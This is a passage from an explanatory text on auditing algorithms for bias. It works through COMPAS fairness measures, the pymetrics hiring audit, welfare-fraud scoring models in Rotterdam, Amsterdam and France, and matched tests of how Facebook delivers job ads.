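Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict patients' future costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs. The other used 128, all about current health, and excluded past spending and demographic details. The smaller model selected more high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because both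 reflect how easily someone gets care, which has little to do with illness.

Their rule is to leave an input out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the errors in the label are purely random, the usual advice holds and more inputs generally help. To check the rule directly, a builder would need data on the true outcome, and could then have used that data as the label. Without such data, the builder has to reason about how the label came to be recorded.

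A small sample of better data may be enough to spot a bad label. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) estimated how much data a model would need to learn the records of Black and white patients in the same risk category. Using 1,024 patients from the same health data, they found a clear racial difference when they defined the high-risk group by total costs, but no significant difference when they defined it by chronic conditions. Someone still has to think of using chronic conditions instead and collect data on them.

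### Two readings of the COMPAS table

Courts use COMPAS, the reoffending score from the earlier tests of amplification, for decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias* that it was biased against Black defendants. They began with two arrests in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 out of 10 for risk. A 41-year-old white man who was caught shoplifting tools, and who had convictions for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later the woman had no new charges and the man was in prison for another theft. Any imperfect forecast will produce pairs like this, including some with the races reversed, so the argument depends on the figures for the other defendants.

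ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports those figures. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 through a public-records request. It matched the scores with later criminal records and counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender. It classed scores from 5 to 10, which COMPAS calls medium or high, as "higher risk".

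| | Scored low | Scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

Both kinds of error worked against Black defendants, who were more often scored too high and less often scored too low. Among people with no new arrest, 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) had received higher-risk scores, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who were arrested again, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had received low-risk scores.

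Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, instead compared Black and white defendants who had received higher scores. Of these, 63 per cent of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 per cent of white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest, so a higher score indicated a similar chance of a new arrest for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. Other defenders of COMPAS showed that it was also calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants had about the same chance of a new arrest at each score from 1 to 10.

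ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the table. Chouldechova's proof that the two findings go together needs four quantities for each group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group with a new arrest.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people scored higher who have a new arrest.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest who scored low.
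- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest who scored higher.

Take a group of N people. The number with a new arrest is pN, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

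FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups, but that their base rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 43 per cent, in the group with the higher base rate, and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65, or about 29 per cent, in the other. When two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ unless their base rates are equal or the score makes no false flags.

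In Broward County the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The false negative rates differed too, which widened the gap in false positives. If COMPAS had missed the same share of white reoffenders as Black reoffenders, 28 per cent, the same formula would put the white false positive rate at 32 per cent instead of 23. Chouldechova notes that the group with the higher base rate will generally have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

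A court could still choose a different compromise within the formula. If PPV had to stay equal, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may be better, in some cases, to let PPV differ a little, which a court could do by setting a different threshold for each race. The court would then be deliberately treating defendants differently by race, and a score of 5 would no longer have the same consequences for everyone.

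The measure that should matter depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives low scorers one penalty and high scorers a longer one. She shows that, among defendants who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward figures and ten extra days in jail for a high score, the difference is about two days per person. Where a high score brings help instead, as in the care-management programmes, people wrongly given low scores have the stronger complaint.

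Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as great for Black people as for white people. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as great. This doesn't establish that race itself affected the COMPAS scores, since the system also uses questionnaire answers that the adjustment did not include.

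ProPublica also applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), and so included too many reoffenders in its data. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the predictive values. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Arrest is not offending

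Both sides of the COMPAS argument treated a new arrest as a new offence. Chouldechova points out that, according to FBI figures of the time, American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives probably reoffended without getting caught. Uneven policing can therefore distort an auditor's comparison of groups, as well as the predictions of a model trained on the arrests.

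Suppose that 60 per cent of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and that the police catch 85 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 65 per cent of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, as in Broward County. These catch rates are invented, but the court records alone can't rule them out. Even if the scores were calibrated, so that Black and white defendants with the same score had the same chance of a new arrest, the Black defendants would be less likely to have committed a new offence.

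Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests to explain why adding an input to a model can do harm. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for that person, and a judge who reads the prediction as a measure of danger will wrongly conclude that they are the more dangerous of the two.

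The example assumes that neighbourhood has little effect of its own on offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues varied this assumption, using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies and simulating their later offences. Leaving neighbourhood out gave better predictions of offending if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Nobody can observe which is true, though the choice to include neighbourhood or leave it out affects who stays in jail. Programs that direct police patrols have a similar problem with arrest data.

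### Four million job applications

The largest audit of this kind, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already in the job from random profiles in its database. The models therefore favoured applicants who played like the current staff. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend", and on average 58 per cent did. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because positions drew 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to read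 them all. They don't know what each employer did with the recommendations.

They looked for "adverse impact", the American legal term for a hiring procedure that selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. This figure is the impact ratio. Because a low ratio can come from chance when numbers are small, the difference must also be statistically significant:

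z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and q is the combined selection rate. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose a model recommends 60 per cent of 200 white applicants and 45 per cent of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.5, so the position shows adverse impact. With 80 white and 40 Black applicants and the same rates, z is 1.6, which is not significant, so the position passes.

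Across all the applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, well above the limit, which agrees with the company's published analysis. But the rule is meant for examining an employer's selection for a particular job. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 136 of the 772 with enough data on Black applicants failed. Some will fail by chance in so many tests, so they applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5 per cent. After the correction, 82 positions still failed, or 10.6 per cent of the 772.

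Those positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74 per cent of all applications from Asian applicants. The games contain no names or schools, and pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from every model before clients use it.

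Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses a warehouse job and a finance job to show how pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity. To put numbers on this, suppose 200 Black and 200 white people apply for each job. The warehouse model recommends 160 Black and 120 white applicants, and the finance model recommends 80 and 120. Across both jobs, each group gets 240 recommendations from 400 applications, so the ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 1. For the finance job alone, it is 0.67.

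Pymetrics probably passed overall mainly because large gaps in a minority of positions were diluted by small gaps in many others. Gaps in opposite directions cancelling out probably mattered less, because after correction only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Either way, an auditor who pools the data will miss the positions with large gaps. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

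### Rejected by every employer

Because one company screened applicants for 156 employers, its records also show whether the same people were turned down everywhere they applied. Ten per cent of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 per cent (about 20) of the 522 people who applied to ten.

Some people will be rejected from every job they apply for even if employers decide independently, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many to expect. They kept each position's rejection rate but imagined a different, randomly chosen applicant at each one. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The actual rates of rejection from every position were well above the expected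 rates for every number of applications.

Part of the reason is that applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so most models scored the same performance. Employers also shared 42 of the models, and anyone rejected by one of these at one company would also be rejected at any other company using it.

Independent decisions are a demanding standard, though, because if some applicants are better suited to office work than others, careful employers who never spoke to each other would still tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections closely matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. But Kline and colleagues had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes the main reason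 for careful employers to agree. The comparison therefore shows that agreement isn't inevitable, but not how much of the agreement at pymetrics came from using a single vendor.

In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of people, and obtained results for 939. At least 52 models would have recommended each of them, but real people apply to far fewer jobs. When the researchers limited each person to positions that attracted similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below one in a thousand. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

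### What the records leave out

Bommasani and colleagues can't determine whether the people pymetrics rejected would have been good at the jobs, because nobody observed them doing the work. This is a general problem when a score decides who gets an opportunity. An employer can calculate what share of the people it hired did well, which corresponds to PPV, but it can't calculate the false negative rate without knowing how many good workers it rejected. The COMPAS data have a milder form of this problem, since people in jail have little chance to commit a new offence outside. The hospital study largely avoided it because doctors kept recording the health of patients who never entered the programme.

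An adverse impact finding is based only on selection rates, not on applicants' later performance. It can start a legal investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may be able to show that the procedure serves a business need. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory model available.

Courts are beginning to hear claims that automated hiring tools discriminate. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, discriminated against him by race, age and disability in more than a hundred job applications. Workday denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. That procedural ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

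Missing demographic data limit an audit even when the scores are complete. About 60 per cent of the pymetrics applicants had no race on record, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact. The true percentage could still be higher or lower than 10.6, because the people who chose to state their race may differ from those who didn't.

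None of the three audits includes data on how people made these decisions before the software arrived, so none can establish that a system was worse than the human judgment it replaced. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical risk scores tend to be more accurate than professionals, and warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines. In hiring, the closest comparison comes from Kline and colleagues, who found that 7 per cent of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. That is lower than the 10.6 per cent at pymetrics, but it comes from invented applicants with similar qualifications, and some of those employers probably used screening software too. The pymetrics study shows large disparities at particular positions, but it has no figures on how the 156 employers chose applicants before they hired pymetrics, so it cannot establish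 the claim in Stanford HAI's article that the tools "increase racial bias".

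## Opening up the models that score benefit claimants

ProPublica had the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants but not the formula, so it couldn't work out how changing one detail about a person would have changed their score. Anyone who has the model can change the detail and run it again. Journalists in Europe have done this with programs that welfare agencies used to choose whose benefits to investigate. These programs encode a view of which claimants deserve suspicion, and an investigation can be distressing even for someone who has done nothing wrong. In Rotterdam, investigators on home visits reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

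Outsiders rarely get access to the models that score benefit claimants. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a nonprofit newsroom, says it made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a working model.

### What Rotterdam handed over

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how they spent nearly two years obtaining its code, a list of its 315 inputs, the city's own evaluations and finally the trained model. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The web page that displayed the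 charts also contained the data, row by row and without names, which the city had left there by mistake. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are much less forthcoming.

The inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on things such as physical appearance. The model was a chain of 500 small decision trees. Each tree makes up to nine checks on a person's data and adjusts the score to correct the errors of the trees before it. The effect of one check depends on the others, so nobody can read the influence of an input such as sex from the code, and the journalists had to measure it by experiment.

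### Two copies of the same people

They began by comparing people as they were, for example the scores of the women in the file with those of the men. Then they made two copies of the whole file. In one they set everyone's sex to male and in the other to female, left the remaining entries alone, and ran the model on both. Any difference between the copies must come from the entry for sex. They counted people as flagged if they scored above the level that marked off the top tenth of the original file, and compared the copies:

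relative flag rate = share flagged in copy A ÷ share flagged in copy B

Researchers can also test a closed system with matched pairs, but here the journalists could alter thousands of real records as often as they liked.

Comparing groups and altering records can give quite different results. Parents made up almost 1.7 times as large a share of the flagged group as of the whole file. When the journalists changed everyone into a parent of one child, however, that group's share of flags was only 1.09 times the expected share. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from other characteristics they tended to share, such as having been in a relationship, and altering the records alone would have missed it. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing sex alone made a difference of almost 0.02 because other characteristics partly offset the penalty. Comparing the groups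 alone would therefore have underestimated how much the model used sex.

Age had the largest effect. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 for the oldest ages to 0.559 for the youngest. Setting all the language measures to poor Dutch made people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as setting them to good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin. But language matches origin only loosely. Turkish speakers were flagged less often than expected, while people with the language code "0", a code the city could not explain, were flagged more often.

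Combining characteristics produced much bigger differences. When the journalists edited every record to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they edited every record to describe a single Dutch man. They built these profiles from traits they already knew raised or lowered the score, so the result shows how far the score could move, not how the model treated typical members of the two groups. Editing records can also create very rare combinations, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. A second run on synthetic data gave mostly similar results.

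### How well the score predicted violations

Rotterdam evaluated the model and found it 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. About 21 per cent of randomly picked recipients had broken some rule, so the model would find a violation in roughly 32 per cent of cases. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, called the model "essentially random guessing" after reviewing the city's performance curve for Braun and colleagues.

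These two verdicts differ less than they appear to. Suppose that 2,100 of 10,000 recipients have broken a rule and the city investigates the 1,000 with the highest scores. If 32 per cent of those investigations find a violation, the city catches 320 of the 2,100, or 15 per cent, and investigates 680 people who did nothing wrong. Investigating 1,000 recipients chosen at random would catch about 210. The "violations" also included failures to report a change in income or living arrangements, which may not be deliberate.

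Braun and colleagues could not calculate wrongful-flag rates for each group because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. They could show that the model flagged young people more often, but not whether young people broke the rules more often.

Rotterdam accepted the findings and told the journalists that its own tests had suggested the same. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021. Its code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged too many people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that officials could have identified the biases before using the model, by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. The paper dates the end of the system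 to 2023, after the journalists' report, but the city had stopped using it about two years earlier. A WIRED story reprinted by PS News (2023) attributes the 2021 suspension to criticism from government-backed auditors, who found among other things that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

### What past investigations teach a model

The same story reports that Rotterdam trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. The city had chosen some people at random, some after anonymous tips, and some for "theme" investigations of a whole category, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of the random sample.

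A model like this compares violators with non-violators among the people investigated, so a group doesn't automatically look riskier because officials investigate it more often. How officials choose whom to investigate matters more. Suppose that 20 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men break a rule. Officials investigate women mostly after tips, which prove correct half the time, and men mostly in broad sweeps, which find the usual 20 per cent. In the training data, women appear two and a half times as likely as men to break the rule, and the model will flag women first. Braun and colleagues describe this mechanism without figures and don't know which groups it affected in Rotterdam.

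Officials' suspicions can also enter the model through its labels, if investigators search some people's homes more thoroughly or more readily record their ambiguous cases as violations. If officials rarely investigated a group, the model has little data about that group to learn from. In Rotterdam, age influenced the score more than any other input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the city's recipients would have included about 880.

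### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city knew about earlier failures and followed most of the standard advice for avoiding them. Smart Check would replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model had 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, but they trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

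Unlike the journalists in Rotterdam, the city could compare wrongful flags, because it had investigators check whether flagged applications really needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
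| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants needed investigation. Fairness measures conflict when base rates differ like this, as they did for COMPAS. The city adopted the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Staff decided which applicants counted as needing investigation, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation.

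By the city's measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model had learned from the city's past investigations, but its bias ran in the opposite direction to the caseworkers', so it had not simply reproduced or amplified theirs.

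To correct the bias by nationality, the designers changed how much each training example counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between deserving investigation and patterns in the 15 inputs that correlated with nationality. Wrongful flags became almost equal for the two groups, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

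The correction widened other gaps, including the one for full-time parents, who had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city had not looked at parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the figures for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women at a disadvantage.

### The live pilot

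In the summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal in bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it, since nearly 1,600 applications is a small number once divided by nationality and outcome. The designers had also balanced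 the errors for one set of applicants, which did not guarantee balance for the next. By then the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers' screening, because the model had replaced it.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check in November 2023, though the project manager would have liked another 12 months of testing. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds the decision difficult for that reason, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, points out that nobody tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Better bias figures would not have answered the objection of a council representing benefit recipients,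 which had opposed Smart Check because it considered the whole experiment disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The official register entry, City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use since September 2023. After an update in September 2025, the entry still gave the city's findings from before the pilot, that the model assessed applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally than the existing process did.

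### A French score trained on random checks

CNAF, the French family-benefits agency, pays more than 13 million households and has scored its claimants since 2010. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* explains how the newspaper Le Monde obtained the full code for two older versions of the scoring model and a partly blacked-out copy of the one then in use. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, had already won a ruling that CNAF should release the older code. The journalists had the formula but no records of actual claimants.

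The formula is simple. Each fact about a household carries a positive or negative number of points, and the program adds them up and converts the total:

risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Most people the model flagged scored at least 0.6, which requires a total of about 0.41. Someone who scores 0.52 has a total of 0.08, so adding a third of a point to the total is enough to reach a score of 0.6. In the version used from 2014 to 2020, it could matter whether a claimant had last emailed the agency two months ago or three.

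The journalists had no real claimants to rescore, so they fixed a few facts for each profile and let all the others vary. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who worked and received disability benefit averaged 0.66. Each figure is the formula's average output over all totals between the lowest and highest the profile allows. These are not averages for real families, in which age, income and having children are correlated.

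CNAF trained the model on households it had checked at random, so the training data did not depend on whom officials had suspected. The model also predicted errors reasonably well. Of the households it flagged from 2019 on, 35 per cent had to repay money, compared with about 15 per cent in random checks from 2016 and 2017. Low-income households still scored higher, partly because their benefits depend on frequent declarations of changing income, which give them more chances to make a mistake.

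The model's label covers only overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months, and leaves out cases where CNAF has paid too little. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a quarter of the money that its checks correct is owed to claimants. The agency defends the label by saying that 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments. That is a reason to expect checks for overpayments to find more, but the label still directs the agency's effort towards recovering money from claimants.

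In 2023 CNAF said that it used its variables "without discriminatory intent", and its director confirmed that it had never audited a model for bias. In January 2026 it introduced a new model and published the code. The new model excludes sex, nationality, address and contacts with the agency, but keeps income and benefits. In the version for periods before the agency began filling in income forms automatically, the model assigns a household that receives more than €250 a month of the top-up for low earners 2.7 times the odds of a large overpayment that it assigns an otherwise identical household without the top-up. CNAF argues that such inputs are unavoidable when most of the benefits at risk depend on income.

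Fifteen organisations challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. In October 2025, France's rights ombudsman told the court that CNAF had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate. Ten more organisations had joined the challenge by January 2026. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), published that month, La Quadrature du Net welcomed the release of the code but called transparency alone insufficient.

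### Between the score and the decision

Even complete access to a model does not reveal how much harm it caused. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Officials used a machine-learning model, since abandoned, to pick some of the parents they investigated. The Dutch data protection regulator criticised the model for using people's income and whether they were Dutch nationals. But Braun and colleagues point out that it remains unclear how large a part the model played, so the 35,000 accusations cannot serve as a count of its errors.

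In the French case, the parties disagree about how far the score determines what officials do. European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. CNAF gave the court figures on how many people its staff had checked within 12 months of a score, which La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* reproduces:

| Score | Share checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 28% |
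| 0.7–0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9–1 | 63% |

CNAF emphasises that staff did not check 37 per cent of the highest scorers, which suggests that they used their own judgement. La Quadrature du Net emphasises that the chance of a check rises with the score. Both points are true, but the figures combine regional offices that apply different cut-offs, so the score could be more decisive within each office than the table suggests.

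The score may also influence how inspectors carry out the check. In a study that CNAF commissioned, Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when a household had been selected and to conduct their inquiries accordingly. CNAF's figures give little support to that presumption, since only 7 per cent of the checks prompted by the score in 2024 found fraud. If inspectors search harder when the score is high, they will find more mistakes in those households, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

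Many investigations begin without a score. In 2024 the French model prompted 46 per cent of CNAF's home visits, and the rest came from other sources, such as reports from outside and inconsistencies in the files. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) went to court over benefit checks that CNAF had carried out at the request of the police rather than because of a score.

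## Sending matched test cases from outside

Joe Collier exposed the bias at St George's with a rough form of the matched test, which required neither the program's code nor a file of past decisions. In a matched test, the tester sends a system inputs that are identical except for one attribute and checks whether the output changes. Anyone who can submit a case can run such a test, even on a commercial system whose owner discloses nothing. The tester also chooses each case's attributes, which avoids gaps in demographic data like those in the pymetrics records.

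The method comes from field studies of employers. In one from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, using names common among either Black or white Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5 per cent rate for Black-sounding names.

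Those employers could infer race only from a name, and the test assumes that the name signals nothing else they might care about. If some employers took certain names as a sign of a poor family, the gap in callbacks would still be real, but part of it would reflect class.

### One audience, many ads

It is hard to invent convincing Facebook users in large numbers, so auditors of advertising vary the ad instead of the user and keep the target audience the same. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They gave all their job ads the same target audience, but the audience Facebook actually reached differed by job. In the most extreme cases, it was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs. The racial makeup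 of the audience also varied between housing ads.

The unevenness arises in an auction that Facebook runs whenever it has space to show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose an employer bids $10 per click, and Facebook predicts a 2 per cent chance that a man will click and a 1 per cent chance that a woman will. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 20 cents in the man's auction and 10 cents in the woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 15 cents in both, only the man sees the job ad. An auction can turn a modest difference in predictions into an all-or-nothing difference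 in who sees an ad, much as a classifier does when it always picks the more likely label.

Ali and colleagues found that an ad's budget alone could also skew delivery. The same ad's audience was over 55 per cent male on a very low budget and under 45 per cent male on a high one, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them.

To test whether Facebook was responding only to viewers' clicks, Ali and colleagues made ads with stereotypically male or female images that were more than 98 per cent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the image. Facebook also delivered these male and female versions differently, so its software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would want them.

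An advertiser might never suspect any of this. Facebook's reports broke audiences down by gender but not by race, and people who never saw a job ad had no way of knowing they had missed it.

### Two employers, one kind of job

A platform could reply that lumber workers and cashiers need different skills, and that it merely found the qualified people. American law allows employers to advertise based on genuine qualifications. To address this defence, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) paired ads for similar jobs at employers or in industries with different proportions of women in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*.

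| Job | More male | More female |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers male | Instacart: over 50% of drivers female |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of employees female | Netflix: 35% of technical staff female |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% female at car dealerships generally | Reeds Jewelers: 62% female at jewellery shops generally |

Both ads in a pair ran at the same time, to the same audience, with neutral wording. If the platform considered only qualifications, the share of women among the people shown each ad should have been about the same. On Facebook it differed significantly in all nine trials, three for each job, and the differences followed the gender makeup of the existing workforces. On LinkedIn the difference was significant in only one of nine trials, and only barely. Nine independent trials would produce at least one false alarm about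 a third of the time.

The LinkedIn results are less certain than the Facebook ones. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from the county where each ad appeared, but LinkedIn withheld the county for 31 to 44 per cent of views in one set of trials. In the driver trial from that set, women made up 49 per cent of the identifiable views for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart. There were about 900 identifiable views in total, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

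Some of the skew on Facebook came from the advertiser's choice of goal. Imana and colleagues first asked Facebook to show their ads to people likely to act on them. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but a gap still appeared in at least two of the three trials for each job.

Men may be keener than equally qualified women to click on an ad from Domino's. Predicted engagement would then explain the skew, but for a job ad that is probably a weaker defence than a difference in qualifications. The tests also can't establish amplification, because Imana and colleagues could compare two ads with each other but did not know what share of the people online at the time were women.

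### A settlement and two rulings

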